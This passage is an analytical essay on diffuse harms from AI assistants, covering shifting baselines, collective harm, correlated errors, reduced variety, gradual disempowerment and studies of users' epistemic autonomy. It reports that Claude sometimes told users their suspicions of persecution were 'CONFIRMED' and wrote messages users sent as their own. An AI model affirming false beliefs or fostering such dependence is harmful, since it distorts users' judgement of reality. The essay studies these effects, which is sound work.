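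### Shifting baselines

Daisy could see the change in Freetown because she had been there before the storage tanks. Someone who moved in last year would think the present grass was normal. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this problem "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. Each generation of researchers judged fish stocks against those at the start of their own careers, so a long decline looked small to each of them. The geographer Jared Diamond calls a similar process "creeping normality", in which people accept a large change because it happens in small steps.

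This can happen without anyone being careless. Suppose the engineers in an office can find 80% of faults without AI, and that this figure falls by two percentage points a year, reaching 60% after ten years. If each engineer stays for two years, each sees a fall of at most four points. If nobody notices a drop of less than five points, the decline goes unnoticed. Giving the same test every year would reveal it, so old tests are worth keeping.

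Shifting baselines also hide improvements. An engineer who gets an answer in ten seconds soon forgets that she used to wait days for the one colleague who knew. People who remember the past may also remember it as better than it was. Even an accurate record of the past doesn't show what would have happened without AI. An office that was losing its best engineers to a competitor might have seen its scores fall anyway.

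### Ordinary change and unfalsifiable harm

Nixon answers the objection that all this is ordinary social change by arguing that "change is a cultural constant but the pace of change is not". Pace matters when a replacement takes time to develop. If juniors stop learning from their colleagues within a year, and the firm needs five years to set up proper training, several years of recruits miss out. Speed does little damage when the replacement already exists, as it did when people stopped memorising telephone numbers, and hardly anyone thinks of that change as violence.

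Nixon also warns against assuming that damage will repair itself. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US government agency had concluded that natural processes would mostly keep oil from a deep-water spill away from the coast. The belief that society will adapt to AI could be complacent in the same way, although people do adapt, often quickly. Sceptics are right to object when someone describes a change as harm without identifying a loss.

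A harder problem is that a claim of invisible harm may be impossible to disprove. Someone defending the claim can treat users' complaints as evidence of slow violence, a lack of complaints as evidence that the violence is out of sight, and a study that finds nothing as evidence that the harm is delayed. Davies, though sympathetic to the concept, warns that people can stretch "violence" until it covers everything "and therefore nothing".

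Nixon can reply that the harms he describes are invisible only to people who aren't looking. If Schecter had found the same dioxin levels in Bien Hoa as in Hanoi, that would have counted against Nixon's account. The reply works for Agent Orange because somebody measured the dioxin. It doesn't automatically apply to lost judgement or trust, where the person making the claim still has to say what to measure.

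People can also demand more evidence as a way to stall. Nixon cites the novelist Michael Crichton, who argued in 2004 that climate policy should wait for twenty more years of data, although the US National Academy of Sciences had already concluded that humans were warming the planet. A government may sensibly take cheap precautions against a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, but it should describe them as precautions and not cite them later as proof that the harm was real.

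### What a testable claim must specify

A claim of slow violence is testable only if it specifies an outcome, a baseline, a population and a period. "AI is eroding engineers' judgement" is too vague on all four. A better version might be that, among engineers in their first three years of work, those who use an assistant for all their work will after two years find fewer faults without it than similar engineers who use it only for paperwork. The difference would be at least 0.2 standard deviations.

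The outcome is how well engineers find faults unaided, which matters only if they will sometimes have to do it. Researchers should also record how well both groups work with the assistant, since an engineer can get worse at working alone while their overall performance improves. The baseline group uses the assistant only for paperwork. Comparing the engineers with people who have no assistant, or who have a patient senior colleague, could give quite different answers.

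Whether a study finds a harm can depend on which population it covers. Suppose 80% of a firm's engineers are experienced and gain 0.1 standard deviations, while the other 20% are new and lose 0.4. The average change is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0, so a study of the whole firm would find no effect. Choosing the population after seeing the results would be just as misleading, because in a large enough firm some group will always have done badly.

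The period matters because a slow harm may be too small to detect at first. If new engineers lose 0.01 standard deviations a month, they will have lost 0.06 after six months and 0.24 after two years. A six-month study could easily miss the loss, so finding nothing would be weak evidence against the two-year claim. But if a claim has no period, no study that finds nothing can refute it, because its defenders can always say the study was too short.

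Teo's claim about individuals could take the same form. People whom a welfare office wrongly accuses of fraud might be less likely to get the accusation withdrawn within two years if software selected them than if an official did. If good records from several countries showed no such difference, that version of the claim would be wrong, however badly the Dutch authorities treated those families.

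## How harmless outputs add up

Even a claim that specifies an outcome, a baseline, a population and a period may not explain how thousands of acceptable answers would produce the harm. The harm could come from contributions too small to notice, a slight shift across a whole population, mistakes that coincide, or feedback that pushes an institution past a threshold. Each mechanism needs different evidence, and each can fail to operate.

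### Contributions too small to notice

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. As Sanchez describes the case, each torturer turns a dial that slightly raises the current in all the victims' machines. Together, the thousand turns put every victim in severe pain, but no victim would feel any difference if one torturer left his dial alone.

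Parfit thought that all of them act wrongly, because an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to "a set of acts that together harm other people". Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, replies that this doesn't settle which acts belong to the set. If a turn of the dial makes no difference, the torturer can deny that it was among the acts that did the harm. The engineer's case has the same form if each of her seven thousand answers reduced her skill by too little for any test to detect.

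*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) argues that when many acts together cause harm, some of them must make a difference. Often most acts do nothing and a few trigger a large change. For example, suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect is 1/25 × 25 = 1 extra chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced every bird he sold. In general, if *n* people act, their acts together bring a benefit *g* and a harm *B*, and each has the same chance of triggering the harm, then the expected value of one act is *g/n* − *B/n*. This is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total benefit.

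The torture machine looks different, because each turn adds some current but none seems to add any pain. Kagan thinks this description contradicts itself. With no current, the victim will say there is no pain. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, the victim would say the same at the thousandth setting, which we know to be agony. At least one step must therefore feel different, even if the only sign is that the victim hesitates before answering. By the same reasoning, if the engineer can no longer find a fault that she would have found a year ago, there must have been an AI answer after which she would have missed it.

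Nefsky has also criticised this argument. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) says that Nefsky exposed serious gaps in it but did not show that its conclusion is false. Gunnemyr thinks the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold somewhere, though perhaps one that nobody can perceive. Crossing an imperceptible threshold would not be a harm if only felt differences matter.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on what victims can feel. Suppose a lottery sets the machine at random to a level from 0 to 999, and someone proposes to raise whatever level comes up by one. If no single step makes the victim worse off, the proposal looks harmless. But the new lottery runs from 1 to 1,000, so its only effect is to replace a one in a thousand chance of no pain with a one in a thousand chance of agony, which is clearly worse for the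 victim. Elga concludes that the torturers' excuse fails, because it assumes both that no step makes the victim worse off and that an act is permissible if it is certain to make nobody worse off, and the lottery shows that these can't both be true. This is a convincing reply to the claim that small contributions can't matter, but it doesn't establish how much any particular contribution matters.

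Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks that the expected effect of one act is often close to nothing. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if sales ever passed 18,000, but sales never come near that threshold, so buying one shirt has practically no effect on how many he prints. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers, so the expected effect of one act can be far smaller than the average effect of all such acts. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, so an act that does cross one has a larger effect. He concedes that people who know they are nowhere near a threshold can expect to make no difference.

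Both are right about some offices. Suppose a senior engineer holds a weekly question hour and will cancel it for good if fewer than five people come. A junior who asks an AI assistant instead has almost no effect on anyone else if twenty people usually attend, but could easily end the hour for everybody if attendance is usually around five. The assistant's answer would be equally good in both offices, and only someone who knew the attendance could tell them apart.

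Judging acts by expected value also means treating acts with the same effects alike, whoever performs them. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, compares Ms Lavish, who takes her SUV out for fun most Sundays, with Ms Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods. If two of their trips produce the same emissions and the same pleasure, then by this standard either both are wrong or neither is. But frequent and occasional users of an AI assistant probably differ in how much skill they lose. Someone who asks one question a week still gets plenty of practice, whereas someone who asks thirty a day may get very little.

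Unlike these people, a developer that makes its assistant slightly more confident changes every answer at once, which is like turning all thousand dials. The developer therefore can't claim that its decision makes no difference, even if an individual user could.

### A small shift in a large population

Parfit's victims all end up in pain, but a small change can also do a lot of damage while leaving nearly everyone unharmed. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained the same pattern in prevention, where the small change is beneficial. In *Strategy of prevention* (1981), Rose estimated that if men changed their diet enough to lower their cholesterol by 10%, about one in fifty would avoid a heart attack. The other forty-nine would keep to the diet for forty years and perhaps get no benefit. Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for the fact that a measure can do a great deal for a population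 while offering little to each person in it.

Harm can follow the same pattern, as it did with the engineers' fault-finding scores. Suppose overconfidence follows a bell curve, and people more than two standard deviations above the average, about 2.28% of the population, make dangerous decisions. If AI use raised everyone's overconfidence by 0.1 standard deviations, that threshold would be 1.9 standard deviations above the new average, and about 2.87% of people would be beyond it. Roughly 6,000 more people per million would then make dangerous decisions.

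This calculation, like the one for the engineers, assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount. In the table, the average shift stays at 0.1 and only its distribution across people changes.

| What happens | Share beyond the line | Extra people per million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shifts by 0.1 | 2.87% | About 6,000 |
| A random tenth of people shift by 1, the rest not at all | 3.63% | About 13,600 |
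| The average rises by 0.1 and the spread shrinks by 5% | 2.28% | None |

In the last row, AI use makes people slightly more overconfident on average but also more alike, and these effects cancel exactly, so the share of people past the danger line doesn't change. That could happen if an assistant encouraged timid people and restrained reckless ones. A study that reported only the average would give the same figure for all three rows, so researchers who worry about dangerous decisions also need to count the people near the line.

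The calculation also relies on a sharp line between safe and dangerous levels of overconfidence. Blood pressure does not become dangerous at one exact value, and overconfidence surely doesn't either. The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If assistants made everyone less overconfident by 0.1, about 4,900 people per million would move back to the safe side of the line.

There is good evidence that some traits shift across whole populations. Rose and Day (1990), in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, compared adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. Populations with higher average blood pressure had more people with hypertension, with a correlation of 0.85. But everyone in a country may eat similarly salty food, while people use AI assistants in very different ways, and many don't use them at all. For AI, a uniform shift is therefore a convenient starting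 assumption that researchers would have to check. They would also need a large sample to detect an average change of 0.1.

### The same mistake everywhere

Neither of these mechanisms requires an assistant to make a mistake. When it does make mistakes, whether they fall on the same people can matter more than how many there are. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers err independently, the chance that a good applicant is rejected everywhere is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use one system that always gives the same applicant the same verdict, the chance is one in ten.

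| Employers' systems | Chance of rejection everywhere | Good applicants excluded, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | 10⁻¹⁰ | Practically none |
| Five employers share one, five use their own | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Nine employers share one, one uses its own | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| All ten share one | 0.1 | 100,000 |

In every row, the error rate per decision is 10% and the average good applicant receives one wrongful rejection, so an output-level evaluation would give all four arrangements the same score. With a shared system, 90% of good applicants get ten offers, of which they can accept one, and the other 10% get none. These exclusions are an example of correlated failure, in which the same error occurs in many places at once because they all use the same or similar systems.

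The second row shows that almost nobody would be shut out if half the employers shared a system, but it assumes that the other five err independently. That assumption is optimistic, because human recruiters read the same CV, may share the same prejudices, and could all reject someone for the same gap in employment. The right baseline is how often people already fail everywhere without AI, which is certainly more than one in ten billion. A shared system might also make fewer mistakes than ten separate ones, and its developer can correct a mistake for all ten employers at once.

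Two firms that share a hiring algorithm can hire worse people overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, where "monoculture" means that all the firms use the same algorithm. In their model, firms hire one after another, each taking the best remaining candidate on its list. If two firms share a ranking, the second to choose gets the second candidate on it. If that firm made its own ranking, it would often get its own first choice, because the other firm would have hired somebody else. Each firm may still do better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does. The proof shows that this can happen under stated conditions, but it doesn't establish how often real employers meet them.

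*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looked for such effects in data. It defines "outcome homogenisation" as the tendency of the same people to receive the same outcomes from different decision makers, and measures it by dividing the rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate that independent errors would produce. Systems trained on the same data reliably scored higher. Results were mixed for systems built from the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt for particular tasks, and depended on how developers had adapted it.

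Buying models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, models that picked among them at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These models also make fewer errors, so people wouldn't necessarily be better off with worse ones, but a second model is a weaker check on the first than it appears.

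### Loss of variety

Models can also produce outputs that are too similar, even when none of them is wrong. Two collections of a hundred short stories could be equally well written, but with a different plot for every story in one, while every story in the other is about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter. A judge who reads a single lighthouse story may love it and can't know that the other ninety-nine have the same plot. Variety is a property of a set, so measuring it requires comparing texts with one another, which grading them one at a time doesn't do.

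*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment in which about 300 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers who didn't know which stories had involved AI rated the stories by writers offered up to five ideas about 8% more novel than the stories by people who worked alone. The less creative writers gained most. But the stories in the AI groups were more similar to one another than the stories written alone, by about 11% for writers offered one idea.

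Writers were randomly assigned access to the model, so both results are effects of that access. Each writer would be sensible to accept the help, but a magazine editor who received all the stories might prefer that fewer writers had used it. The experiment used one model from 2023 and gave people brief, ready-made ideas, so its percentages are weak evidence of how a present-day assistant would affect a novelist who argues with it for a month.

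Later research shows that the similarity extends across companies. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and tested more than 70 language models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, nearly all the answers fell into two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. A user who asks three competing assistants for different ideas may well get the same idea from all of them.

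People often use river metaphors too, so showing that AI has reduced variety would take a comparison with what people write unaided. There is also some evidence that models can produce a wider range of metaphors than they usually do, and that developers and users can recover much of that variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models for several answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer, which made the results in creative writing between 1.6 and 2.1 times as diverse.

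*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics in research that used AI was about 5% narrower. This resembles what happened to the story writers, on a much larger scale. However, the scientists chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have preferred popular topics with plenty of data. Much of the research also used older kinds of machine learning, not chatbots.

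Whether less variety is a harm depends on the task. Nobody benefits if ten assistants give ten different figures for the income tax threshold. Variety is valuable when people are searching for an answer that isn't yet known. Ten research teams that try ten plausible approaches to a disease have a better chance of finding a treatment than ten teams that all try the most promising one.

### Thresholds and feedback

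All of these mechanisms can work without feedback, which occurs when an effect helps to cause more of itself. Suppose juniors ask their colleagues ten fewer questions a week because they have an AI assistant. The colleagues get out of the habit of answering, and every two lost questions discourage one more. The total loss is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches 20. If every ten lost questions instead discouraged eleven more, the losses would grow at every round until nobody asked anything. An office with the weaker feedback and one with the stronger could look identical in the first month.

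*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* describes how a chain of software components can amplify an effect without a feedback loop. In one example in the paper, from Neumann and Singh (2026), an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a third supplies an intervention plan, so a passing complaint leads to a formal report. Each component does roughly its job, and testing any one of them alone might not reveal the problem.

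Some researchers fear that the same could happen to whole societies. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes that smaller disruptions could gradually weaken economies, governments and trust until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. This accumulative hypothesis differs from the way people usually imagine existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in what humanity can achieve. They usually picture a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent machine.

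She illustrates it with an imaginary world in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, governments fail to cooperate, and regional wars spread. Without the earlier damage, people might have recovered from the blackout.

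The scenario explains the idea clearly, but it is only partly about diffuse harm. Deceptive deepfakes, engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids are each harmful on their own, and evaluating individual outputs is a sensible way to test whether a model will help with them. The hypothesis is closer to the engineer's case where it concerns lost jobs and weakened trust, which can result from uses that nobody would object to individually.

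Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is evidence that shocks spread, but most economies recovered from it, and the same connections carried vaccines. She also considers the objection that accumulating risks are too complex to predict, and answers that acknowledging complexity is an advantage because it encourages monitoring. That is a reason to collect data, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true.

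She also compares accumulating AI risks to greenhouse gas emissions, which individually seem minor. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in parts per million and add up emissions from cars and power stations, but there is no common unit for a deepfake, a lost job and a privacy breach. Kasirzadeh leaves testing the hypothesis with simulations to future work, so for now it describes a possible route to catastrophe without estimating its probability.

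Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any attack or malfunction. In their account, these systems serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human work and thought. If AI does more of that work, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content than one funded by taxes on their wages.

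Competition would drive the change, since a firm that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. The change would then be hard to reverse, because companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. People as a whole could lose control even if every system followed its instructions perfectly and every output passed inspection.

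They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them. Only the second would be obvious to someone looking at living standards.

There is solid evidence that the economy still depends heavily on people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers have received around 60% of its income for over a century. These figures don't show that the dependence is ending, or that governments would neglect people once it did. Many states already support pensioners who no longer work, though pensioners vote and have working relatives. The argument about incentives is plausible enough to justify tracking these figures, and a sustained fall in workers' share of income would make it considerably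 stronger. The predicted loss of control depends on whether the feedback is closer to 0.5 or to 1.1, which is unknown.

### When small effects don't add up

Small effects accumulate only if they mostly point the same way. Suppose an assistant nudges a million people's opinions by one unit each, in random directions. The nudges largely cancel, and the total is typically within about 2,000 of zero. If the assistant instead nudges everyone by a hundredth of a unit in the same direction, the total is 10,000. A tiny bias can therefore matter more than large random errors, which is a reason to test models for consistent leanings. Random nudges can still do harm, because they spread opinions out and may push more people past a dangerous threshold even if the average doesn't change.

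Neumann and Singh note that one part of an AI system may also dampen or nullify the effects of another, as when a filter removes an overconfident sentence before the user sees it. People around the system can do the same. An assistant that makes a doctor slightly hasty may do no damage in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every prescription, but that check may become less reliable if the pharmacist starts to rely on the same assistant.

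Other effects fade. Suppose relying on an assistant lowers the engineer's score on a fault-finding test by one point a week, but ordinary practice restores a tenth of whatever she has lost so far. She is down one point after one week and 1.9 after two. As her loss approaches ten points, practice restores nearly a full point each week and the decline levels off. Multiplying the first week's loss by 52 would predict a loss of 52 points after a year, but the true figure would be just under ten. Researchers therefore need to measure recovery as well as loss before projecting the harm found in a short experiment over a year of use.

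People also correct effects that they notice. A firm whose juniors can't find faults may bring back training or require them to work without AI one day a week. Magazine editors who are tired of lighthouses can ask for something else. Kasirzadeh allows for this by including partial recoveries in her sketch of accumulating risk. Correction is less likely when people get used to a slow change, or when the person who could fix the problem isn't the one who suffers from it. For example, juniors who have nobody to ask would like the question hour back, but the senior engineer who would have to run it benefits from having that time free.

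## Epistemic autonomy: the ability to judge for oneself

People have to notice a harm before they can correct it, so a loss of the judgement they need to notice harms could be unusually hard to correct. Philosophers discuss this kind of judgement as epistemic autonomy, the ability and disposition to form and revise one's beliefs by one's own judgement, including judging whom to rely on. The definition includes reliance so that trusting a doctor or a map doesn't automatically count as giving up some autonomy.

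### Relying on others well

Some philosophers use "epistemic autonomy" to mean relying only on oneself, but mostly to argue that such autonomy isn't worth having. Matheson and Lougheed, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2022 collection on the subject, quote Elizabeth Fricker's description of a supposedly ideal person who "takes no one else's word for anything". Fricker thinks that anyone like us who tried to live this way would be paranoid, incoherent or not very bright. John Hardwig says that if he tried, he would end up with "uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". An engineer who refused to trust manuals, colleagues or published code would build very little.

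In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson calls this person the Maverick and contrasts him with the Codependent, who defers to others on nearly everything, including whom to defer to. Matheson thinks both manage their intellectual lives badly. An autonomous person judges well when to rely on her own thinking and when to rely on other people's, acts on those judgements, and does so because she cares about the truth.

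Autonomy can even require deference. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) argues that if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working it out myself, I should let the authority's belief replace my own reasons. She allows that an inanimate object such as a GPS can be an authority in this sense, so presumably a good AI assistant can be too.

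Matheson objects that doing one's best is not always enough to govern oneself well. A user might think hard about whether her assistant is wise and conclude that it is because it keeps agreeing with her. She may be governing herself well by Zagzebski's standard, but not by Matheson's. Matheson's standard is easier to use in research because researchers can compare how much people rely on an assistant with how often it is right. Zagzebski's depends on conscientiousness, which is hard to observe.

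Thomas Scanlon, whom Matheson and Lougheed also quote, argues that an autonomous person may rely on someone else's judgement but must be ready to give independent reasons for thinking that judgement likely to be correct. An engineer passes this test if she can explain why she accepts her AI assistant's answers about common functions but checks what it tells her about security, but not if all she can say is that she always asks it.

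In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) accepts that for nearly any question someone else is better placed to find the answer, but holds that thinking it through can be valuable even when it doesn't lead to the answer. One reason is that nobody can pass on understanding the way they can pass on a fact. Another is that other people benefit when experts judge independently. Three doctors who separately reach the same diagnosis give a patient stronger evidence than three who conferred. If all three asked the same AI system, their agreement would be weaker evidence, even if each had good reason to ask.

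A community can lose autonomy even if its members rely on AI sensibly. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) does not object to mathematicians depending on AI as such. But it argues that a community has lost a form of intellectual autonomy if it depends entirely on systems it cannot question, scrutinise, replace or govern, even if those systems are extremely reliable. People have always depended on things they can't inspect, but that is a weaker defence of such dependence when nobody can inspect them. Most people who can't check a bridge, for example, rely on engineers who can.

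### False beliefs and lost skills

An assistant could weaken people's ability to find out what is true without giving them false beliefs, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose it tells an engineer that a piece of published code is safe when it has a known flaw. She now has a false belief, but she can still look the code up. Her colleague has received a thousand correct answers and believes nothing false, but no longer knows how to check them. An evaluation of individual outputs could catch the wrong answer given to the engineer, but it would miss her colleague's lost ability to check because every answer the colleague received was correct.

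Researchers can look for bad outcomes, such as false beliefs, in what people say to an assistant, but finding out whether people have lost a capacity, such as the skill of checking claims, usually requires taking the assistant away.

### What 1.5 million conversations revealed

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for bad outcomes in 1.5 million conversations with Claude on the consumer site Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were working at Anthropic, which runs the site, at the time. The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest.

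| Kind of distortion | In the forest example | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | She comes to believe the forest is degraded scrubland | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | She adopts, under unnoticed pressure, the view that economic needs come first | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | She has the AI write her public comment, which misstates her position | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

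The table separates potential from actual disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what users value or what they do after closing the window. Sharma and colleagues illustrate potential with a doctor, who controls prescriptions and knows more than the patient. The doctor could disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves. They counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation itself contained a sign of it, such as a user having acted on a false belief. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me".

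Severe potential was rare. Even the most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 of these. That figure counts conversations, not people, so it could mean 76,000 users who each have one such conversation or a much smaller number who have them repeatedly, which would be a different problem.

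The rates were much higher when people discussed their personal lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5% of those on health and 5% of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use. These percentages include moderate cases, so they are not comparable with the 0.076%, but they suggest that the overall rate is low partly because so many people use Claude to write code.

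Some of this harm is not diffuse. In some severe cases Claude told users that their suspicions of organised persecution were "CONFIRMED", and anyone could object to that reply after reading it alone. The conversations about romance are more like the engineer's case. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, users asked what to write to someone they were interested in, sent Claude's wording almost unchanged and came back for the next message. It is kind to help a nervous person with one message, but if Claude helps with all of them, the other person may be getting to know Claude rather than the user.

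Some philosophers think there is something wrong with adopting moral beliefs on someone else's word, although deferring to an archaeologist about the age of a pot is fine. If they are right, asking Claude whether a partner is "toxic" is worse than asking it about fractions, even when the answers are equally good. Zagzebski disagrees. She thinks people can justify moral deference in the same way as any other kind, but that nobody can get moral understanding from an authority's word alone.

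### GPS and the skills worth keeping

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to perceive the world accurately, to sense what they value or to act on it. In their view, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS is no less empowered.

This limit is sensible, but it is less clear for map-reading than for navigating by the stars. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who had relied more on GPS had poorer spatial memory when they had to navigate without it, including in a three-year follow-up. Most of them can presumably live with that, but a driver with no sense of direction may also fail to notice when the GPS is wrong, and noticing such errors is part of judging what to rely on. The same is true of an engineer who can no longer check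 code. Both may still have every belief they need today but no longer be able to discover if one of those beliefs is false.

### More potential, and more approval

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

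The cause of the increase is unclear. Anthropic released new models at about the time of the sharpest rise, but the increase was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. People also brought more personal topics to Claude, but that doesn't fully explain the increase either, because the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have grown more comfortable disclosing distress. The rates may also have risen only among the conversations that users rate. If better models make fewer obvious mistakes, users report fewer mistakes, and troubling conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones.

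Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Approval was also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where there were signs that they had acted against their own values. This makes sense, because users can regret a message they sent, but they have to realize a belief is false before they can regret holding it.

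High approval is poor evidence that a conversation left someone's autonomy intact. Matheson borrows the philosopher Marina Oshana's example of Harriet, who is happy to be subservient to her husband because everyone around her has taught her that she is inferior, and who is not autonomous despite being content. But approval isn't evidence of harm either. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer, and some users wanted a direct answer, got a good one and were right to be pleased.

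The ratings matter more if developers train models on them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies so that developers can train an assistant to give higher-scoring ones. On 360 prompts they designed to draw out disempowering replies, it neither strongly favoured such replies nor reliably discouraged them.

The study's main limitation is that, for privacy reasons, it examined each conversation in isolation. If the engineer asked thirty questions every working day for a year, her roughly seven thousand answers would have appeared as unconnected transcripts, most of them rated harmless. Sharma and colleagues argue that small distortions compound as people end up in situations that reflect those distortions rather than their values. This is plausible, but their data can't confirm it because they don't link a person's conversations over time. They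 also think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, since someone who regrets taking advice may never tell Claude.

The rates could also be too high. A language model rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This standard is fairly loose, because rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. Severe reality distortion is so rare that wrongly flagging one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would add 0.05 percentage points, about two-thirds of the reported rate. People also hear from friends, horoscopes and internet forums that their ex was a narcissist, and there is no baseline for how often these users would have heard it without AI.

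### Fractions without the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 people in the United States, that tested how people perform alone after an AI assistant is taken away. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with ones as easy as 5/6 − 1/3. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. It already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem without penalty, and Liu and colleagues used skipping as their measure of giving up.

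| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group, comparison group | Effect size | Skipped: AI group, comparison group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | −0.45 | 20%, 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71%, 77% | −0.20 | 10%, 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | −0.42 | 8%, 1% | 0.42 |

The AI groups solved fewer problems alone in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although the difference in skipping in the second experiment could have been due to chance.

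The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by asking GPT-5. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left more weak students in the AI group. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI. Its comparison group also lost a sidebar partway through, though theirs contained only solutions they had already seen. The effect on solving fell from −0.45 to −0.20, and the second figure is the better estimate for fractions.

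How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. The 12% who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%, even though the comparison group had also worked without AI. Those people were probably better at fractions, or more determined, from the start. The results fit the idea that only direct answers do damage, but because people chose how to use the assistant, similar differences may explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

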